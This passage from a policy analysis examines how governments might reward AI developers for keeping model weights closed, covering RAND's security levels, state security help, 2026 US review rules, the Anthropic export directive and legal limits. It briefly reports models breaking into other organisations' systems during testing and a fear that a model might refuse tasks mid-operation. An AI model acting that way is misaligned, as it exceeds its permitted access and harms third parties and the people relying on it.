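NAIRR is an especially poor place to add a requirement to keep weights closed, because its partners gave their machine time to a programme for open research. Nvidia and Microsoft, two of the largest donors, also signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights and might withdraw their support for NAIRR. A separate fund would avoid that conflict, but it would compete with other uses of public money. The $139 million for one run is more than the $100 million that NSF plans to spend on up to ten regional computing hubs for researchers and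 students.

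## Security help as the reward

A promise to keep weights closed achieves little if someone steals them. A criminal could post the file online, and a foreign intelligence service could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. A government that wants weights to stay closed could therefore offer firms help guarding them.

RAND, an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently (*Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024). It cites a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Theft is attractive because the thief avoids nearly all the cost of development. RAND gives a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but estimates that producing 750 words with such a model costs less than half a cent.

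### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and employees of frontier AI companies. It identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each based on the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
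|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access, through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
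| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, except when serving users |

The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a standard for AI data centres at that level.

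Developers don't publish their security levels, as a speaker points out in *Security*, a talk on protecting closed weights, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts the frontier companies broadly at SL3 and notes that Anthropic has also adopted some measures close to SL4, such as limits on how fast data can leave its network. If that estimate is right, the companies could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined foreign government.

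The essay also describes recent lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. A few weeks earlier, the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. The essay doesn't report a theft of weights in either case, but the first shows how outsiders can get in through a supplier.

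SL3 may also protect against fewer attackers than it did when RAND defined it. According to the same essay, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If AI models now give criminals skills that only states used to have, a firm will need stronger defences just to keep criminals out.

### What a state can supply

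A wealthy firm can hire guards, engineers and commercial security testers, but some kinds of protection are available only from a government. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who was also first author of the RAND report, proposes a national programme to provide that protection.

An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is targeting a data centre or trying to recruit one of its engineers, but it can share the details only with people with security clearances. Nevo therefore proposes faster clearances for key employees, along with regular and emergency warnings to the industry.

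Governments can also vet staff more thoroughly than employers can, because they can search intelligence files for a candidate's links to a foreign intelligence service. Nevo wants federal agencies to develop a screening process for people with access to sensitive AI systems. This might require exceptions to employment law, for which the nuclear industry provides a precedent.

Nevo proposes testing firms' security with quarterly mock attacks led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. Their teams would use secret software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with a real employee's login details. Commercial testers can't reproduce the most advanced of these methods. However, an agency that breaks in through a secret flaw may be using the same flaw against foreign targets, so it may not want to explain how it got in, and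 the firm wouldn't know what to repair.

A data centre that meets SL5 would be the most expensive form of help. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests that the government own them and private partners help operate them. The government would first build small prototypes that could run models but not train them. These could also serve as emergency storage for a model found after training to be dangerous, which is when a government would most want the model's weights to stay closed.

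A government can physically protect a firm's data centres and give the firm priority help after a break-in. The firm could pay private specialists to repair its network, but only a government can arrest a spy or put diplomatic pressure on the country that sent one.

Nevo gives two reasons why firms spend too little on security. A firm bears only part of the harm from a theft, and heavy spending puts it at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. Security help is therefore an unusual reward for closure, because it makes theft of the weights less likely even at a firm that would never have published them. Free computing time for such a firm does nothing to keep its weights closed.

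### What the United States and Britain already provide

President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSPM-11, on 5 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports that it gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. That deadline fell on 3 October. *Speed over Caution*, an online summary of the memorandum, says the partnerships are meant to cover threat intelligence, joint mock attacks, staff vetting and data centre security. These measures are close to those on Nevo's list. The memorandum also called for a plan that includes high-security computing facilities.

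The NSA's AI centre would handle part of this work. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, an NSA page that uses the centre's new name, describes the centre's task as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry. A developer that supplies the Pentagon easily fits this description, but a start-up with no defence customers might have to argue that its model was important enough to protect.

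The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) mainly tests models. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. All the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by that May, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The June 2026 order on pre-release review added a classified role for the NSA.

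Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models with the cooperation of their developers. Its tests of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 support the conclusion in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that AI is rapidly improving at cyberattacks. Such tests show how much damage a thief could do with a model, but not how easily the thief could steal it. British firms seeking protection against theft can turn to the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes guidelines for developing AI securely. Anyone can read these guidelines, including firms that publish their weights, so the government can't offer them as a reward for keeping weights closed.

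### Trading protection for visibility

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, contains the closest published argument for using security help in a bargain. It concerns internal deployment, in which a developer uses an AI system within the company without offering it to customers. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, where governments can't see them.

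Stix and colleagues suggest that a company show selected agencies what its internal systems can do, who may use them and how they performed in tests of dangerous capabilities. In return, the government could offer protection for data centres, teams to assess threats, specialised training and priority help during incidents, as well as energy or faster permits. They add that the government may need this information anyway, because the right defences depend on what a system can do and how the company uses it.

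The report doesn't propose paying firms to keep weights closed, and its argument only partly applies to that idea. Showing test results to an agency takes a developer some time and means giving up some secrecy, but not publishing a model could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. A benefit large enough to persuade firms to share test results may therefore be much too small to persuade them to keep weights closed. Still, if a government already knew what a firm's unreleased models could do, it could more easily decide which ones the firm should promise to keep closed.

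### Why the benefit selects its own recipients

RAND notes that securing copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A firm that intends to publish its weights next month would therefore have little use for an isolated network or a guarded vault after that. This means a government can offer every frontier developer help with protecting weights and expect the most interest from those that intend to keep them closed. It doesn't need to study each firm's release record or design a menu of agreements.

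This selection is imperfect because a firm that publishes its weights still has other secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, which exist in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal some of them in a short conversation. Meta publishes some models but would also want protection for its strongest ones, which it keeps closed. Staff vetting and warnings about spies would help both kinds of firm, whereas secure storage for a particular model helps only a firm that keeps its weights closed.

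Suppose Firm M, the hypothetical developer with a release gap of $400 million, keeps its weights closed and has a 20% chance of losing them to a thief. The theft would cost it $250 million in sales, so its expected loss is $50 million. Government help reduces the chance to 4% and the expected loss to $10 million, which saves M $40 million. M also saves $20 million that it would have spent on its own security, so the help is worth $60 million. These figures, like the others in M's account, are assumed.

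If M's earlier valuations already include the risk of theft, this help raises the value of staying closed from $500 million to $560 million and reduces the release gap to $340 million, so M would still publish. Even with the free training run worth $139 million and the legal immunity worth $80 million, the gap would be $121 million.

Better security couldn't close the gap by itself. If the government eliminated the risk of theft, M would save $50 million in expected losses and $20 million in security spending, so the help could be worth at most $70 million to M, however much the government spent on it. It would protect the income M earns from a closed model, but wouldn't replace the additional income M would have earned by publishing.

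Security help would change the decision of a firm that expects to earn only a little more from publishing its weights than from keeping them closed. A start-up might expect to earn $30 million more from publishing, partly because it doubts it could keep its weights safe anyway. Security help worth $60 million would be enough to persuade it to keep them closed.

Making the help conditional on M staying closed adds little to this incentive. Suppose $15 million of the $60 million comes from protecting M's training methods, which would still be secret if M published the weights. The release gap would then fall by $45 million if the government helped M regardless of its decision, and by the full $60 million if it required M to stay closed. Legal immunity for every developer would reduce M's gap by only $20 million, because immunity is useful to M whether it publishes or not.

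Guards and isolated networks don't prevent distillation, which RAND includes among its 38 methods of attack. A rival can use the ordinary service that a closed developer sells to collect a model's outputs, then train its own model to imitate them. The developer therefore also has to watch for suspicious customers and limit how much they can use the service.

### What the help would cost

A government team that tests a firm's defences may see the weights, the source code and perhaps customers' data. The NSA is both a cybersecurity agency and a signals-intelligence agency, as *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* explains, so it may want to use the models it helps protect. In August 2026, Defense One (2026) reported on the agency's discussions with frontier developers about access. It noted that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a model inside a government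 system or receiving one to test the security of classified networks. An agreement on security help should specify which of these the firm accepts. It could also bar the testing team from passing what it finds to colleagues who gather intelligence.

Stricter vetting would be hard on foreign staff. American security clearances generally go only to citizens, while AI laboratories recruit researchers worldwide. A firm that required clearances for everyone working on a frontier model would lose people it could not easily replace, and some of them might join foreign competitors. It could instead limit the strictest checks to the few employees who can reach the weights directly, and let other researchers work through software that prevents copying. Some of RAND's experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the firm cut the group with direct access to a few dozen people or fewer, while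 others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Security help could also give established companies an advantage. The government has a limited number of skilled testers and would probably send them to the largest developers first. CyberScoop reports that Washington has cut resources for agencies such as CISA, its main civilian cybersecurity agency, and that AI companies have taken over some of the work. If customers saw government protection as a mark of quality, a start-up without it would lose business. Public standards would reduce this problem. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also suggests having large companies pay for security research and share the resulting tools.

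A firm that relied on one government for protection would find it harder to refuse that government's demands. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that NSPM-11 also bars suppliers from disabling systems the military depends on. If a firm kept its weights in a government-owned facility, officials could threaten to withdraw protection in a dispute like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Foreign customers might also hesitate to send data to a company if American intelligence agencies help protect its staff and buildings.

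### Whether states would help anyway

A firm might reply that it doesn't need to promise anything, because the government has its own reasons to prevent theft. This objection is strong in the United States. NSPM-11 directs agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The government also depends on these companies. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they don't own.

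M could therefore refuse the promise and still expect some protection. If the NSA learned that Chinese hackers were about to steal an unreleased M model that could help make biological weapons, it would be unlikely to withhold a warning just because M had not signed an agreement. A threat to withhold urgent warnings would be hard to believe, and carrying it out would increase the risk the government was trying to reduce.

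The government could give warnings and basic testing to every frontier developer and ask for a promise to keep weights closed only in return for expensive help, such as space in an SL5 facility. Such space would be scarce, and it would make little sense to use it to protect weights that a developer planned to publish soon. But the facility would have to be built first, and RAND expected some of the necessary work to take years. By then, open models would probably be as capable as anything a firm is trying to protect today, so the offer would apply to later generations of models.

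## Lighter or faster regulation as the reward

A government can shorten a safety review or lift a restriction within days, much sooner than it can build a secure data centre, and at almost no cost to the treasury. But a shorter review may miss something dangerous, which puts the public at risk. In 2026 the United States gave developers a regulatory reason to publish their weights, because its new review of advanced models covered closed models and, according to several news reports, excluded open ones.

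### What a government can relax

The most obvious regulation to lighten or speed up is pre-release review, in which government testers examine a model before customers get it. Suppose Firm M would earn the $500 million value of its closed model evenly over a year. A 30-day wait then costs M at most 30/365 of that, or about $41 million. M would lose less if customers bought later instead, and more if the model earned most of its money in its first weeks.

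A government can also relax reporting and audit duties, such as writing safety plans and paying outside auditors. If M spent $10 million a year on these duties and relaxing them cut that in half, M would save $5 million a year, which is tiny compared with its release gap.

Federal preemption, in which a national law displaces state laws, would spare developers from following different rules in different states. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so this reward would require Congress to pass a law. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asked for temporary preemption while Congress worked out national rules. The White House included preemption in the legislative priorities it released on 20 March. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues call those priorities short on details in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework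 for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objected that the plan put corporate interests ahead of the public's.

If Congress preempted state laws for every developer, M would save the same amount whether or not it published its weights, and its release gap would stay at $400 million. To reward closure, Congress would have to preempt state laws only for firms that promised to keep their weights closed, leaving states to regulate the rest.

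Permission to serve foreign customers could be worth the most. If M earned 40% of its $500 million abroad, a year-long ban on foreign users would cost it $200 million. If M thought such a ban was 10% likely, protection from it would be worth $20 million. This permission matters much less to a firm that publishes its weights, since foreigners can download them. An export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 even exempted published weights while controlling those of the largest closed models. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

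### The executive order of 2 June

Until June 2026, federal testing of unreleased models depended on developers' voluntary agreements with CAISI, which focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). President Trump was due to sign a broader order on AI and security on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

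On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model" under the classified cyber test. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

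Under the order's text, the 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before everyone else, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. But a developer could also give the government access while finishing its own tests, in which case the review might add no delay. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the full period.

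The order doesn't authorise agencies to require a licence for new models. It also gives developers no right they could enforce in court, so a firm that gave up its freedom to publish in return for a fast review could not sue if the review ran late.

### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days later, the government used a different power, export control, to restrict two closed models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality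 in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models (get around their safeguards). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow technique, which exposed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so it is hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

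In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. The company also said it would give federal testers its frontier models before release (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

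This is the closest American precedent for regulatory relief in return for a firm's promises. But none of the reported promises concerned publishing weights, and the relief only restored what Anthropic had lost less than three weeks earlier. A government that rewards firms by lifting its own recent restrictions may get quick agreement, but other firms will wonder whether it might reimpose them.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

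Before the launch of GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and planned a broad release in the following weeks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participants, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing but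 disliked "the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the restriction as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But Anthropic's best models had gone offline two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. According to The National, at least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with concerns about its actions.

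### How open models escaped review

The June order doesn't mention open weights, and it defines a covered model only by its cyber skills. On 4 August, officials told leading AI companies at a private White House meeting that the new framework would not apply to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Nvidia and Meta reportedly attended along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People familiar with the matter told CNN that the exclusion would last "at least for now" (*Open vs. closed*, 2026).

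Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion of open models from review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that the campaign was right to oppose a ban on open models but went too far in winning them an exemption. The administration also had its own reasons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said it wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours.

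The evidence for the exclusion comes from unnamed sources, because the government had not published the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and lists the range of models it covers among the unresolved points. Officials could narrow or end the exclusion without telling the public.

The administration's later measures dealt with both kinds of developer. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), its terms include internal controls on models during training and deployment, outside audits and board oversight. Meta and Nvidia signed it alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX.

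On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported terms concerns publishing weights. Reflection and Thinking Machines, two of the four American firms most likely to publish a frontier model, did not sign.

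### What the exclusion does to incentives

A developer of a closed model might wait for government testers, let officials influence its first customers and lose access to its market overnight. If it planned to publish the weights instead, it could apparently skip the review. According to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, wrote that a framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

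The risk of a shutdown adds to the cost of waiting. Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. A shutdown of that length would cost M about $25 million at its even rate of earnings. If M put the chance of such a shutdown at 20%, its expected loss would be $5 million. The threat might matter far more to investors. Bove reports that Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, was preparing to sell shares to the public while it faced the threat of another shutdown. If the threat lowered that valuation by 1%, its owners would lose almost $10 billion. But Anthropic was never likely to publish its weights, so reducing the threat would not change its decision to keep them closed.

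The shutdown may also have pushed customers towards open models. The news agency AFP reported in Dawn that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. But the directive to Anthropic came only in mid-June, so it can't explain most of the fall. The higher price of closed models probably matters more.

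While the exclusion lasts, a faster review can at most remove a penalty on closure and can't make closure more attractive than publication, because a firm that publishes faces no review. If M's $500 million value for closure already reflects a 30-day wait, an instant review would raise it to $541 million and reduce the release gap to $359 million. Ending the shutdown risk as well would reduce the gap to $354 million, and M would still publish.

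### Europe and the American states

The European Union's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some of the usual duties, unless the models are among the most capable. Exempt developers don't have to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training data.

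To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and share the model. A licence with commercial limits, like the one for Meta's Muse Spark, may not be open enough. The exemption also ends if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. Both open and closed developers must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attackers. A European developer at the frontier can't avoid these duties by publishing its weights, whereas the reported American exclusion has no upper limit.

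California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't exempt open models either. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. California generally allows 15 days for a report, and New York allows 72 hours.

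The same duties can still be heavier for a closed developer. California requires a large developer to describe how it secures its *unreleased* weights, so this duty loses its purpose once the weights are public. A closed developer can also monitor its users, so it sees more incidents that it might have to report. A state that wanted to favour closure could let firms that keep good logs file simpler reports, but this would be a very small reward. It would probably be worth nothing to Reflection or Thinking Machines if their revenue is still below the threshold.

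### Three ways to design the reward

The government could speed up the review of closed models, review open models more strictly, or give both the same duties. The table shows the effect on M, assuming that M earns the value of either choice evenly over a year and loses the earnings for each day it waits for review. The $500 million already accounts for a 30-day wait, but the $900 million value of publishing assumes no wait.

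| Design | Wait if closed | Wait if published | Value of closing | Value of publishing | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review as reported in August | 30 days | None | $500 million | $900 million | $400 million |
| Quicker review for closed models | None | None | $541 million | $900 million | $359 million |
| Equal duties | 30 days | 30 days | $500 million | $826 million | $326 million |
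| Stricter review for open models | 30 days | 90 days | $500 million | $678 million | $178 million |

Equal duties reduce the release gap by $74 million, nearly twice as much as abolishing the wait for closed models. This is because M has more to earn from publishing and so loses more with each day of delay. Equal duties also don't require the government to stop testing anyone.

MacCarthy supports equal duties for open and closed models, citing Meta as an example. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. He sees no sense in exempting version 1.2 from the same review merely because Meta planned to publish its weights. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommends selecting developers for review rather than individual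 models. That rule would also prevent a firm from avoiding review by announcing that its next model will be open.

Critics reply that reviewing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is true but understates the difference, since only the developer of a closed model can watch for such attempts. A better answer is to test the open model with its refusals removed, as Thinking Machines did with its Inkling models. The review would also have to come before publication and be able to stop it. A voluntary framework can't stop publication, and the June order does not authorise a compulsory one.

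Stricter review for open models affects M's decision the most, but it would penalise publication rather than reward closure. To eliminate the gap through delay alone, the government would have to hold the open version back for about 162 days. That is longer than Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the open models' lag, so the review would amount to a temporary ban. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that precautionary rules of this kind would discourage open development at the frontier.

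Strict rules for open weights could also miss the conduct that prompted them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that Washington's complaints about Chinese developers concerned fraudulent access to American services and smuggled chips. A firm can do both while keeping its own weights closed.

Combining the designs would have more effect. Suppose the government imposed a 90-day review on open models and waived the wait for firms that promised to keep their weights closed. Suppose M also received the legal immunity worth $80 million and the security help worth $60 million. Closing would then be worth $681 million to M and publishing $678 million, so M would stay closed. These figures are invented, and a small error in any of them would reverse the result. But the combination works without free computing time, mostly because M would face the 90-day wait if it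 published.

### Whether relief would make closed models less safe

Closed models can be dangerous too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Rewarding firms with fewer checks for keeping weights closed might reduce the risks of open release but increase the risks from closed models.

A small increase in risk would outweigh the gain from relief. In the liability example, M's closed model had a 0.5% chance of causing an accident that would do $20 billion of harm. If a weaker review raised that chance to 0.75%, the expected harm would grow by $50 million, more than the $41 million that M gains from skipping the wait. The four firms that would keep their weights closed anyway would want the same relief. If they received it and their models were equally risky, the expected harm from all five would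 rise by $250 million. M would still publish its weights unless it received other benefits, so the public might bear the extra risk without any additional firm keeping its weights closed.

Supporters of relief can reply that a review can be faster without being weaker. The government could hire more testers, begin work before training ends and skip repeated tests after minor updates. It could also promise an answer by a fixed date, with an extension if the tests found something serious. These are good ideas, but they cost money, and an agency that can test quickly has little reason to make firms that haven't promised closure wait longer. The reward would be easier to justify if firms that made the promise got priority only when testers were short of time. Even then, that priority might delay the review of a more dangerous model from a firm that declined to make the promise.

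The 30-day limit on reviews leaves little time to cut, and PBS reported that it was shorter than some in the industry had expected. If testers already struggle to find dangerous behaviour in a month, a government shouldn't offer a two-week review as a reward for keeping weights closed.

### Whether large firms would write the rules

Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A reward for keeping weights closed would invite this kind of lobbying, because it would give the largest closed developers a benefit that open competitors could get only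 by changing their business.

The way the administration prepared its framework supports the concern. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration previewed the document to selected technology companies in August and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. On 9 September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its publication. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could strengthen their hold on the market. After its models returned, Anthropic also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. If officials adopted that scale, companies subject to the review would have helped write the standard for it.

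However, the outcome in 2026 is hard to explain simply as closed laboratories capturing the government. Those laboratories had the closest contact with officials, yet the resulting review burdened them and spared their open competitors. Amodei had asked for compulsory testing of both open and closed models, but the government required it for neither. Nvidia, one of the industry's largest companies, was on the winning side of the argument over open weights. Sacks reportedly influenced the June order himself. Large firms lobby on both sides, so a government that wanted to limit their influence would have to watch advocates of open weights as closely as advocates of closed ones.

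Officials can make capture harder by publishing the rules before anyone signs. The coalition accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, and the questions in the classified cyber test are one example. But the government could still disclose who qualifies for faster review, what they promise in return and how long each review takes. Independent testers without contracts from the large laboratories could help set the passing score. Small developers would also need the same chance to apply, along with help to prepare a model for testing, because a company with 50 employees can't spare a team to deal with the government.

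## Legal limits on rewarding a firm for not publishing

A US federal agency can offer a firm a benefit only if Congress has authorized it to, and the Constitution limits the conditions the agency can attach. No court appears to have ruled on a promise to keep model weights closed. But courts have decided many cases about agencies' powers, government funding and competition, and those cases suggest that some incentives would be much safer legally than others.

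### Whether the agency has the power

Agencies already buy software, allocate computing time and warn companies about hackers. To require a firm to promise to keep its model weights closed in return, an agency needs a statute that authorizes that condition as well as the benefit. The table shows what existing statutes probably allow and what would probably need new legislation, though most of this is untested in court.

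| Benefit | What an agency could probably do alone | What would need legislation |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Restrict publication of a model it pays a firm to build or customise | Favour firms for withholding models the government doesn't buy |
| Liability protection | Indemnify a defence contractor for unusually hazardous work | Limit victims' right to sue |
| Compute, power and land | Allocate existing machines and lease federal sites, within each programme's purpose | Create a fund to reward closure, or override state decisions on grid connections |
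| Security help | Share warnings, test defences and grant clearances | Build an SL5 data centre, or make exceptions to employment law |
| Lighter regulation | Speed up a voluntary review | Displace state laws, or make review compulsory |

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government indemnify contractors. It covers work under a government contract, so it wouldn't help Firm M if a criminal misused its commercial model.

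*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that Congress would have to pass a new law before agencies could require approval for model releases. The argument relies on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A voluntary reward is less intrusive than compulsory approval, but the doctrine can apply to benefits too. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court relied partly on it to strike down a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. A pilot agreement with one or two firms would be less likely to be challenged under the doctrine than a preference across all federal purchasing.

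A lot can depend on which statute the agency chooses, as the rulings on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under two supply-chain laws show. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in California, set aside the exclusion under the defence purchasing law, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other, a 2018 law that applies across the government. Judge Lin read the defence law as requiring a hostile motive, while the appeals court found no such requirement in the 2018 law, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Under the 2018 law, it was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic's Claude model might refuse a task during an operation.

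The appeals court split two to one. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. An agency might try to use the 2018 law against a firm that publishes its weights, arguing that attackers could study the same model the government uses. That argument would be hard to extend to models the government doesn't use, because the law is about risks to government systems and most of the harm from an open model would fall on other people.

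The Commerce Department has read its export powers broadly. In June it restricted Anthropic's models through an unpublished letter that reportedly relied on rules about military-intelligence users, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. In November it restricted foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

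Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule also removed the export control on the weights of the most advanced models. Commerce can therefore no longer offer to waive a licence requirement for weights in return for a firm keeping them closed. If it offered not to impose a new requirement, firms could reasonably take the offer as a threat.

### Whether published weights are speech

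If publishing weights counts as speech, the First Amendment makes it much harder for the government to defend a reward conditioned on not publishing them. The closest precedents are about encryption software in the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classified strong encryption as a munition, so he needed a licence to post the program online. He sued, and a trial court held that the program's source code, the text programmers write and read, was protected speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for him. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly did not rule on object code, the ones and zeros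 that a computer runs.

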